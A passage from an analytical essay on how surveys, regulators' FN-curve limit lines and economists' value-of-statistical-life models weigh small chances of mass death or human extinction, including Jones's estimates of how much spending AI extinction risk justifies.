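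Rheinberger (2010), in *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion*, noted that many government agencies still gave extra weight to accidents with many deaths, supposedly because society wanted them to. There had been no evidence that ordinary people wanted this, and his experiments gave evidence that they didn't. The results show that aversion to large death tolls isn't a general rule, but they concern the accidents that such agencies manage, so they can't be used to infer how people feel about the death of everyone.

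Fear may also stop growing at a fairly low number of deaths. *The Risks We Dread* (Galesic and Garcia-Retamero, 2012) describes nine experiments, with participants from several countries, on risks that could kill different numbers of people. Participants feared a risk of 100 deaths more than a risk of 10, but in the experiments that included a risk of 1,000 deaths, they feared it no more than a risk of 100. Galesic and Garcia-Retamero suggest that people are especially sensitive to losing about as many people as they know personally, which is rarely more than 100.

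A person who is equally afraid of two disasters can still see that one kills ten times as many people, and would presumably prevent that one if they had to choose. If badness levelled off as fear does, losing 8.3 billion people would be no worse than losing 415 million, which is absurd, and a 5 percent chance of the larger loss would be far better than the certainty of the smaller one.

People also tend to fear events that kill many at once more than hazards that kill the same number gradually. Many researchers consider this a bias. Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic (2013), in *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks*, used population simulations to test whether this fear might be reasonable, and found that sudden deaths reduced the later population more than the same number of gradual deaths. Someone killed ten years into a gradual hazard may have had two children by then, but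 a sudden disaster at the start would have prevented those births. Bodemer and colleagues expected the difference to be largest when the victims are children or young adults.

These were simulations, so they are not evidence of what people choose or why. But they show that two hazards with the same death toll can differ in how many people live afterwards. Extinction is the extreme case because it prevents all later births, though defenders of person-affecting views dispute that the absence of those people makes the outcome worse.

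### Whether people find extinction uniquely bad

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's guess about how most people compare near-extinction with extinction. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. The researchers used 80 percent instead of Parfit's 99 to make humanity's recovery more believable. Participants who ranked the outcomes in that order then said which difference was greater: between no catastrophe and 80 percent dead, or between 80 percent dead and extinction. The researchers counted those who chose the second difference as finding extinction *uniquely bad*.

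They also randomly gave some people other versions:

- Zebras were the victims instead of humans.
- The catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them.
- An added note asked people to consider the long-term consequences, pointing out that humanity could recover from losing 80 percent but not from extinction.
- The survivors' descendants would live for a very long time in a world without war, crime or sadness.

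| Version | 1,251 Britons | 855 Americans | 196 Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Parfit was right about how most people judge extinction. Schubert and colleagues think these people focus on the victims and forget the long-term consequences, which would explain why both the zebra version and the reminder affected the answers. Among Americans, the effect of the sterility version was too small to rule out chance.

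The very good future had the largest effect, but its description also guaranteed that humanity would recover from the smaller catastrophe, which the original version left open, and included the fact that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Some people may have changed their answer because of these additions rather than because the future was so good.

The percentages also leave out anyone who ranked the outcomes differently. In the original version, this excluded 17 percent of the Britons and a third of the Oxford students. Some may have misread the question, but others may have thought it better for everyone to die than for a fifth of humanity to survive in a ruined world.

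Schubert and colleagues then put the question to 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Among those who gave the expected ranking, 24 of 28 found extinction uniquely bad in the original version, and 35 of 37 did in the version with a very good future. This suggests that the answers reflect a belief that influences people's behaviour, although the participants may have learned it after joining a movement in which Parfit's argument is famous.

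The majority, who don't find extinction uniquely bad, may still reject the expected-loss equivalence, because a person can see some extra loss in extinction and still answer as they did. At today's population, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people would kill 6.6 billion, and going on to extinction would kill another 1.7 billion. A person who counts every death equally would call the second difference greater only if they believed that extinction involves a further loss as bad as at least 5 billion more deaths. For someone who believes this, a 5 percent chance of extinction is as bad as the certain death of at least 664 million people.

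Someone who puts the further loss at 4 billion deaths agrees with the majority but still rejects the equivalence. So does someone who thinks badness grows with the square of the number of deaths. Under that rule, killing 80 percent of people is 64 percent as bad as extinction, so the first difference is greater, but a 5 percent chance of extinction is still 20 times as bad as the certain loss of 5 percent of people.

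### How likely extinction must be to come first

Lucius Caviola, one of the three researchers, later co-wrote *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026). In its surveys, Americans and Chinese people estimated how likely extinction was within about a century, and how likely it would have to be for governments to make preventing it their very highest priority. The median American put the chance at 5 percent and the required chance at 30 percent. The median Chinese answers were 15 and 40 percent. Yet when asked about extinction on its own, 63 percent of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be the highest priority. Other Americans, who ranked it among eight issues, on average placed it behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

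In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first said how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million people would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. Answering this question first lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20 to 9.5 percent. Anyone who goes by expected deaths should set a threshold about 8,300 times lower for extinction than for the city, because humanity is about 8,300 times larger. Even a person who would put the city first only if its destruction were certain should therefore require no more than a 0.012 percent chance of extinction, and the median answer of 9.5 percent was almost 800 times that.

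These people lowered their thresholds but still gave extinction no more priority over healthcare or education than the others did. In another experiment, some participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply probabilities by consequences, and 85 percent of them solved at least two of three practice problems. Coleman and colleagues then told them to apply the method to extinction. Their median threshold was a 20 percent chance, compared with 22 percent for people without the training, and the two groups had the same priorities.

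The training did lower their estimates of the risk, to a median of 5 percent instead of 12. Perhaps the practice problems, one of which involved an unlikely volcanic eruption, made smaller numbers seem more natural. Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be fairly fixed. Or people may have agreed about the stakes but doubted that more money would reduce the risk. This remains possible because the researchers asked only whether society could reduce the risk, not by how much.

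Neither Schubert's team nor Coleman's asked anyone to choose between a chance of extinction and a certain number of deaths. A direct test could ask how many certain deaths would be as bad as a 5 percent chance that everyone dies. People who think the two are equal could answer 415 million, which is 5 percent of the world's population. The test would also need a comparison without extinction, such as a 5 percent chance that 80 percent of people die against the certain death of 4 percent. If people rejected only the gamble that threatened everyone, they would be objecting to extinction itself. Aversion to unlikely catastrophes would be enough to explain their answers if they rejected both gambles equally.

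### Attitudes and right answers

Even a well-designed test would show only what people prefer. In the disease problem, a majority chooses the certain outcome under one wording and the gamble under the other, so a moral argument can't appeal to both preferences. Tversky and Kahneman compare this to mountains whose relative heights seem to change as a traveller moves. They admit it isn't obvious which preference people should give up, whereas the mountains' true heights can be measured.

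Kühberger thinks that framing effects show how well human judgement is adapted to its circumstances, and that calling them irrational is too simple. People may sensibly take a speaker's choice of words as a hint about what matters. That could excuse the students, but a government can't justify a policy by saying it sounds better in one wording.

Schubert and colleagues warn that their participants may not have thought carefully about their answers. Those who did better on a short test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, so the researchers suggest that others might come to agree after more careful thought. That may be true, but the test measures whether people check their first answer to a puzzle. It can't establish whether the absence of future people is a loss, and philosophers who have thought about that question for decades still disagree.

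Careful thought can also reduce catastrophe aversion. Someone who dislikes large accidents may change their mind after learning of Keeney's proof that a preference for avoiding them can mean concentrating danger on a few people. Lichtenstein and her colleagues later argued that officials have a moral obligation to save as many lives as possible, whatever the public feels about large accidents.

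## How regulators and economists value a small chance of many deaths

Some regulators have still written an aversion to large accidents into their rules. When a company wants to run a chemical plant near houses, analysts estimate how often an accident there might kill at least one person, at least ten, at least a hundred and so on. They plot these frequencies against the number of deaths, *N*, to produce an FN-curve. The regulator draws a limit line on the same graph, and the plant's curve should stay below it.

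### Limits on accidents with many deaths

TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of a Dutch engineering textbook, gives the general form of such a line. If *F*(*N*) is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill *N* or more people, the limit is

$$F(N)\le \frac{C}{N^{\alpha}}.$$

*C* sets the height of the line and *α* its steepness. If *α* is 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times as rare. For a plant that can have only one kind of accident, the limit on expected deaths is then the same whatever the size of the accident. If *α* is 2, the larger accident has to be a hundred times as rare.

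The Dutch rule for hazardous installations sets *C* at 0.001 and *α* at 2. It allows an accident with 10 deaths once in 100,000 years and one with 1,000 deaths once in a billion years. That is 0.0001 expected deaths a year from the smaller accident and 0.000001 from the larger, so the limit on expected deaths is a hundred times stricter for the larger accident.

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives a single reference point instead of a line. HSE considers the risk of an accident with 50 or more deaths intolerable if its frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The table extends this point in proportion to *N*, but other extensions are possible.

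| Deaths | British point, extended in proportion | Dutch squared rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion |
| 8.3 billion | 1 in 830 billion | 1 in 7 × 10<sup>22</sup> |

Limits elsewhere differ just as much. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) reports that the acceptable frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year across industries and countries. The extended British figure is less strict than any of these, probably because it is the highest risk HSE will tolerate rather than a level it would call acceptable.

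### Reasons for the lines, and objections

The British figure comes from Canvey Island on the Thames, where people lived close to several large industrial installations. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and after some improvements, ministers judged the remaining risk to be just tolerable. HSE based its general limit on that decision, so the limit reflects what one government accepted in one place.

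Dutch officials justified the square by the public's aversion to large death tolls. According to *Estimating Farmer's risk aversion* (Momal, 2014), a form of this idea predates the Dutch rule. It appeared in the early days of nuclear safety in the work of Farmer, an engineer whose diagram relating accidents to their frequency became famous.

TU Delft also shows how the square can follow from a national limit. Suppose a country has 1,000 plants, each with a yearly probability *p* of an accident that kills *n* people. The standard deviation of the national death toll, which measures how much it varies from year to year, is about $n\sqrt{1{,}000\,p}$. Dutch advisers proposed a cap on the expected deaths plus three standard deviations. If the cap is three deaths a year, and the expected deaths are small enough to ignore, then

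$$3n\sqrt{1{,}000\,p}\le 3,\qquad\text{so that}\qquad p\le\frac{0.001}{n^{2}}.$$

This is exactly the Dutch rule. But the aversion is a starting assumption of the derivation, since someone who cares only about the expected number of deaths has no reason to count the standard deviation at all, let alone three times.

Kent assumes that a risk to everyone is at least as bad as the expected number of deaths happening for certain, and defends this by pointing out that people sensibly pay more for insurance than they expect to get back. The analogy is weak because insurance makes sense only insofar as losing $10,000 hurts more when someone has already lost most of their money, whereas the last victim of an accident loses no more than the first.

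The research on accidents by Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, and later by Rheinberger, undermines the claim that the public wants steeper lines. Andrew Evans and Neville Verlander argued in 1997 that limit lines of any slope can lead to unreasonable decisions. On the extended British line, a plant whose only possible accident kills 50 people once in 4,000 years is over the limit, although it causes 0.0125 expected deaths a year. A plant whose curve runs exactly along the line is within the limit, but it causes about 0.075 expected deaths a year, six times as many, because it can have accidents of every size up to 1,000 deaths.

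Officials don't treat the lines as absolute. Dutch authorities have to give reasons for approving a plant whether it is above or below the line. The safety consultants Burnup and Smith note that HSE sets clear boundaries for the risk to an individual but gives only guidance on accidents with many victims. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which is for inspectors of major industrial sites, describes a policy of not forcing companies to reduce a risk solely because of the possible number of victims. But HSE gives large accidents extra weight when it judges costs. A British company can refuse a safety measure if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* instructs inspectors to consider the chance of "large numbers of people being killed in one go".

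Public feeling can also matter more than the death toll when few people die. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced compulsory licences for companies that run such activities, although it acknowledged that few people had died doing them.

### Extinction by the standards of a chemical plant

A 5 percent chance of extinction by 2100 is equivalent to about 1 in 1,440 a year. The British limit covers events with 50 or more deaths, so it applies to extinction without extrapolation, and this risk is three and a half times the limit. Hubinger's estimate of 10 percent within ten years is about 50 times the limit. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent, or roughly 1 in 20,000 a year, is below the British limit but five times what the Dutch rule allows for an accident that kills ten people.

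The risk to each individual is also above HSE's limit. That limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year for members of the public on whom somebody else imposes a risk, and a 5 percent chance of extinction by 2100 averages about seven times that per year. A limit on individual risk applies equally to a 5 percent chance of extinction and to the certain death of a randomly chosen 5 percent of people, because each person's chance of dying is the same.

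Limits on the number of deaths can distinguish a 5 percent chance of extinction from the certain death of 415 million people, depending on the slope. Suppose each fell within a single year. Both would exceed the extended British line by the same factor, about 41 billion. Under the Dutch rule, the chance of extinction would exceed its limit by 20 times as much as the certain loss would, because the rule squares the number of deaths. Choosing the slope therefore means deciding in advance whether the two are equally bad.

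At 1 in 1,440 a year, the risk is nearly 600 million times the extended British limit for 8.3 billion deaths, which is 1 in 830 billion a year, and about 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> times the Dutch limit. These ratios don't mean much. HSE warns that its figure applies directly only to major industrial sites and may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a stadium, and human extinction is even further from its intended use. The natural risk from asteroids, which Kent puts at one in a billion a year, is already 830 times the extended British limit. No one could prove that an activity meets that limit, because the chance of a mistake in the proof would be far larger than 1 in 830 billion.

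HSE also believes that society finds some consequences too extreme to accept "however small the likelihood". Extinction is an obvious candidate. Taken literally, that principle would forbid any activity that could conceivably cause extinction, and regulators would still need to decide which of those dangers are real.

### The value of a statistical life

Economists use the value of a statistical life to work out how much a government should spend on reducing a risk, which a limit on frequency doesn't show. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This figure doesn't measure what anyone would pay to avoid certain death. Economists often infer it from the extra wages workers receive for slightly more dangerous jobs.

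American government agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million or more. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones multiplies $10 million by a 1 percent risk of death and finds that avoiding that risk is worth $100,000 per person. This is more than the United States' annual output per person, about $85,000. But the payment would protect the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years, and could be spread over the decade or two before the danger arrives.

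Jones compares this with Covid-19. The United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of a year's output against a risk of death of roughly 0.3 percent, so a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile against a risk from AI that is at least as large. He acknowledges that the analogy has many limitations and that there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount. Another limitation is that 0.3 percent is roughly the share of people who died despite the lost output, so it doesn't measure the benefit of staying at home, which was the additional deaths prevented.

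The method overstates what people will pay to avoid large risks. Multiplying $10 million by 5 percent gives $500,000 per person, almost six years of output. For certain extinction, it gives $10 million per person, or $83 quadrillion for the whole world, around 700 years of the world's output. People can't pay more than they have, and each further dollar becomes harder to give up as they cut into food and housing.

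People also demand more money to accept a large risk of death than the standard value per life implies. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner uses the example of Russian roulette, where the chance of death is one in six. At the $7 million per life that he used, the payment for playing one round would be about $1.2 million. The Harvard Crimson, a student newspaper, reports his view that most people would want far more, perhaps many billions.

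Jones's 2025 model allows for some of this. In his main case, the risk is 1 percent and arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a full year's output would remove a quarter of it. A linear approximation suggests spending 40 percent of output every year, but the full calculation gives 15.8 percent, because as spending rises, the remaining money becomes more valuable and each extra dollar removes less risk. Doubling the risk to 2 percent raises the figure by only about half, to 23.2 percent. In a third of his 10 million simulations with other assumptions, the best amount to spend was zero, mainly because the risk was very low or hard to reduce.

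Even 15.8 percent looks too high by Jones's own values. Spending that share of output for ten years costs almost 1.6 years of output and lowers the risk only from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. In his model, a life is worth about 120 years of consumption by the end of the decade, so this reduction is worth about 0.4 years of output (0.0033 × 120), a quarter of what it costs. In the March 2025 draft, Jones appears to compare the whole benefit with the cost of a single year's spending. Posner (2006) warns against this kind of mismatch in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, where he insists on comparing the yearly cost of protection against tsunamis with the yearly expected loss.

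If all ten years of spending count, the same equation gives zero spending for a 1 percent risk, about 8 percent of output a year for a 5 percent risk, and about 16 percent for a 10 percent risk. DT Next, an Indian newspaper, put actual spending at 0.03 percent of the amount Jones said could be justified. A 5 percent risk would therefore still mean that governments and companies spend far too little, provided that money can reduce the risk as effectively as Jones assumes.

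### Economic growth against a risk of extinction

Jones (2023) used an earlier model in *The A.I. Dilemma* to ask what risk of extinction people should accept in return for getting richer. Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone for each year of use. Under the model, society should keep using it until another year of growth is no longer worth that risk.

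The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called *γ* (gamma). If *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. If it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the previous one, and if it is 3, a quarter as much. For any *γ* above 1, well-being has an upper limit, however wealthy people become.

Jones puts the value of a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. This value rises as people get richer, because money matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying. With growth of 10 percent and a yearly risk of 1 percent, society should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption (10 ÷ 1). If *γ* is 1, that takes 40 years, during which consumption grows 55-fold and the total risk reaches 33 percent. If *γ* is 2, it takes four and a half years, and the total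 risk is 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the threshold falls to five times a year's consumption (10 ÷ 2), and society should stop at once for either value of *γ* because a year of life is already worth more than that.

In a second version of the model, people face a single risk of extinction when they adopt the technology. The table shows the highest risk worth taking if the alternative is ordinary growth of 2 percent a year.

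| *γ* | Growth of 10% a year | Unlimited consumption at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

A 5 percent risk is therefore easily worth taking for growth alone if *γ* is close to 1, very slightly too high if *γ* is 2, and much too high if *γ* is 3. When *γ* is 3, even unlimited wealth doesn't justify that risk. Longer lives justify more risk, because they are a benefit of the same kind as the loss and aren't subject to the limit on how much wealth can benefit people. Bostrom's 2026 argument for an early launch depends on the same effect. The model also implies that poor people should accept more risk than rich people, since they gain more from growth, but the same decision would apply to everyone.

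Jones notes that his planner treats the death of 10 percent of the population as equivalent to a 10 percent chance of extinction, because each person's risk is the same. He adds that many people feel the two are different, and that someone who agreed with them might accept less risk than the table shows. The equivalence is an assumption of his model and of any calculation that multiplies the value of a statistical life by everyone's chance of death, so the results aren't evidence for it.

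### A price for extinction, or no limit to the price

In his 2004 book *Catastrophe*, Posner put a price on extinction and applied it to the particle collider at Brookhaven, whose safety reports Kent had criticised. The Harvard Crimson gives the danger he calculated as 600 expected deaths. With six billion people alive at the time, that corresponds to a chance of 1 in 10 million. Posner priced the extinction of humanity at $600 trillion, a figure that Mises Daily, a libertarian website, ridicules as an unintended reductio ad absurdum of his whole method. At that price, the danger costs

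$$\$600\ \text{trillion}\times\frac{1}{10\ \text{million}}=\$60\ \text{million},$$

which a government could compare with the value of the collider's discoveries.

Harvard physicists rejected the probability, telling the newspaper that there was no such danger. The price is just as open to dispute, because it comes to $100,000 for each person alive at the time, one seventieth of the $7 million that Posner used elsewhere. At $7 million each, the same danger would cost $4.2 billion. In a talk described by Reason magazine, he priced a biological attack that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion, including $300 trillion for pain and suffering. That is more than his price for the death of everyone on Earth.

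In the same talk, Posner also ran the calculation backwards, which avoids estimating a probability. The American government was spending $2 billion a year on research to prevent such an attack. Dividing this by $1 quadrillion gives 1 in 500,000. He argued that the spending was too low if the yearly chance of an attack was higher than that, and he believed it was. The argument assumes that more research would prevent an attack, and it still requires putting a dollar value on the harm an attack would cause.

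In *The Big One*, a review of Posner's book, Parson (2007) agrees that the dangers Posner describes deserve more attention. But he finds the cost-benefit framework thin and unevenly applied, and thinks the persuasive arguments are those specific to each danger.

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman reached nearly the opposite result in a 2009 paper on climate change. His "dismal theorem" holds that the amount people should give up today to protect themselves against catastrophe has no upper limit if two conditions hold. The first is that the value of an extra dollar grows without limit as people approach having nothing. The second is that the probability of disasters falls too slowly, as their severity increases, to offset that growth.

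Suppose climate change might halve consumption, or halve it twice, or three times and so on, and each further halving is a third as likely as the one before. If *γ* is 2, each halving makes an extra dollar four times as valuable. The contribution of each step to the expected value of a dollar saved for the future is then 4/3 times that of the previous step, and the total

$$1+\frac{4}{3}+\left(\frac{4}{3}\right)^{2}+\left(\frac{4}{3}\right)^{3}+\dots$$

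grows without limit. If each halving were only a fifth as likely as the last, the steps would shrink by a factor of 4/5 and the total would be finite. Weitzman argued that people who have to learn about extreme events from limited data can't rule out the slowly falling probabilities.

He did not conclude that society should spend everything on the climate. An analyst can get a finite answer by setting a floor below which consumption can't fall, or by putting a finite value on the survival of civilisation, much like a value of a statistical life for everyone at once. But the answer then depends heavily on the floor or value chosen, and nobody knows how to choose it. Posner had the same difficulty with his $600 trillion. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. He also objected that its assumptions imply people would pay any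 amount to avoid even a minute chance of losing all consumption.

The theorem assumes that it is infinitely bad for people's consumption to approach zero while they go on living. Jones gives death a fixed value, so in his models extinction is a finite loss, and a 5 percent chance of it is five times as bad as a 1 percent chance. If extinction were infinitely bad, a 5 percent chance and a one-in-a-billion chance would have the same infinite expected loss, and nobody could use expected losses to decide which to reduce first.
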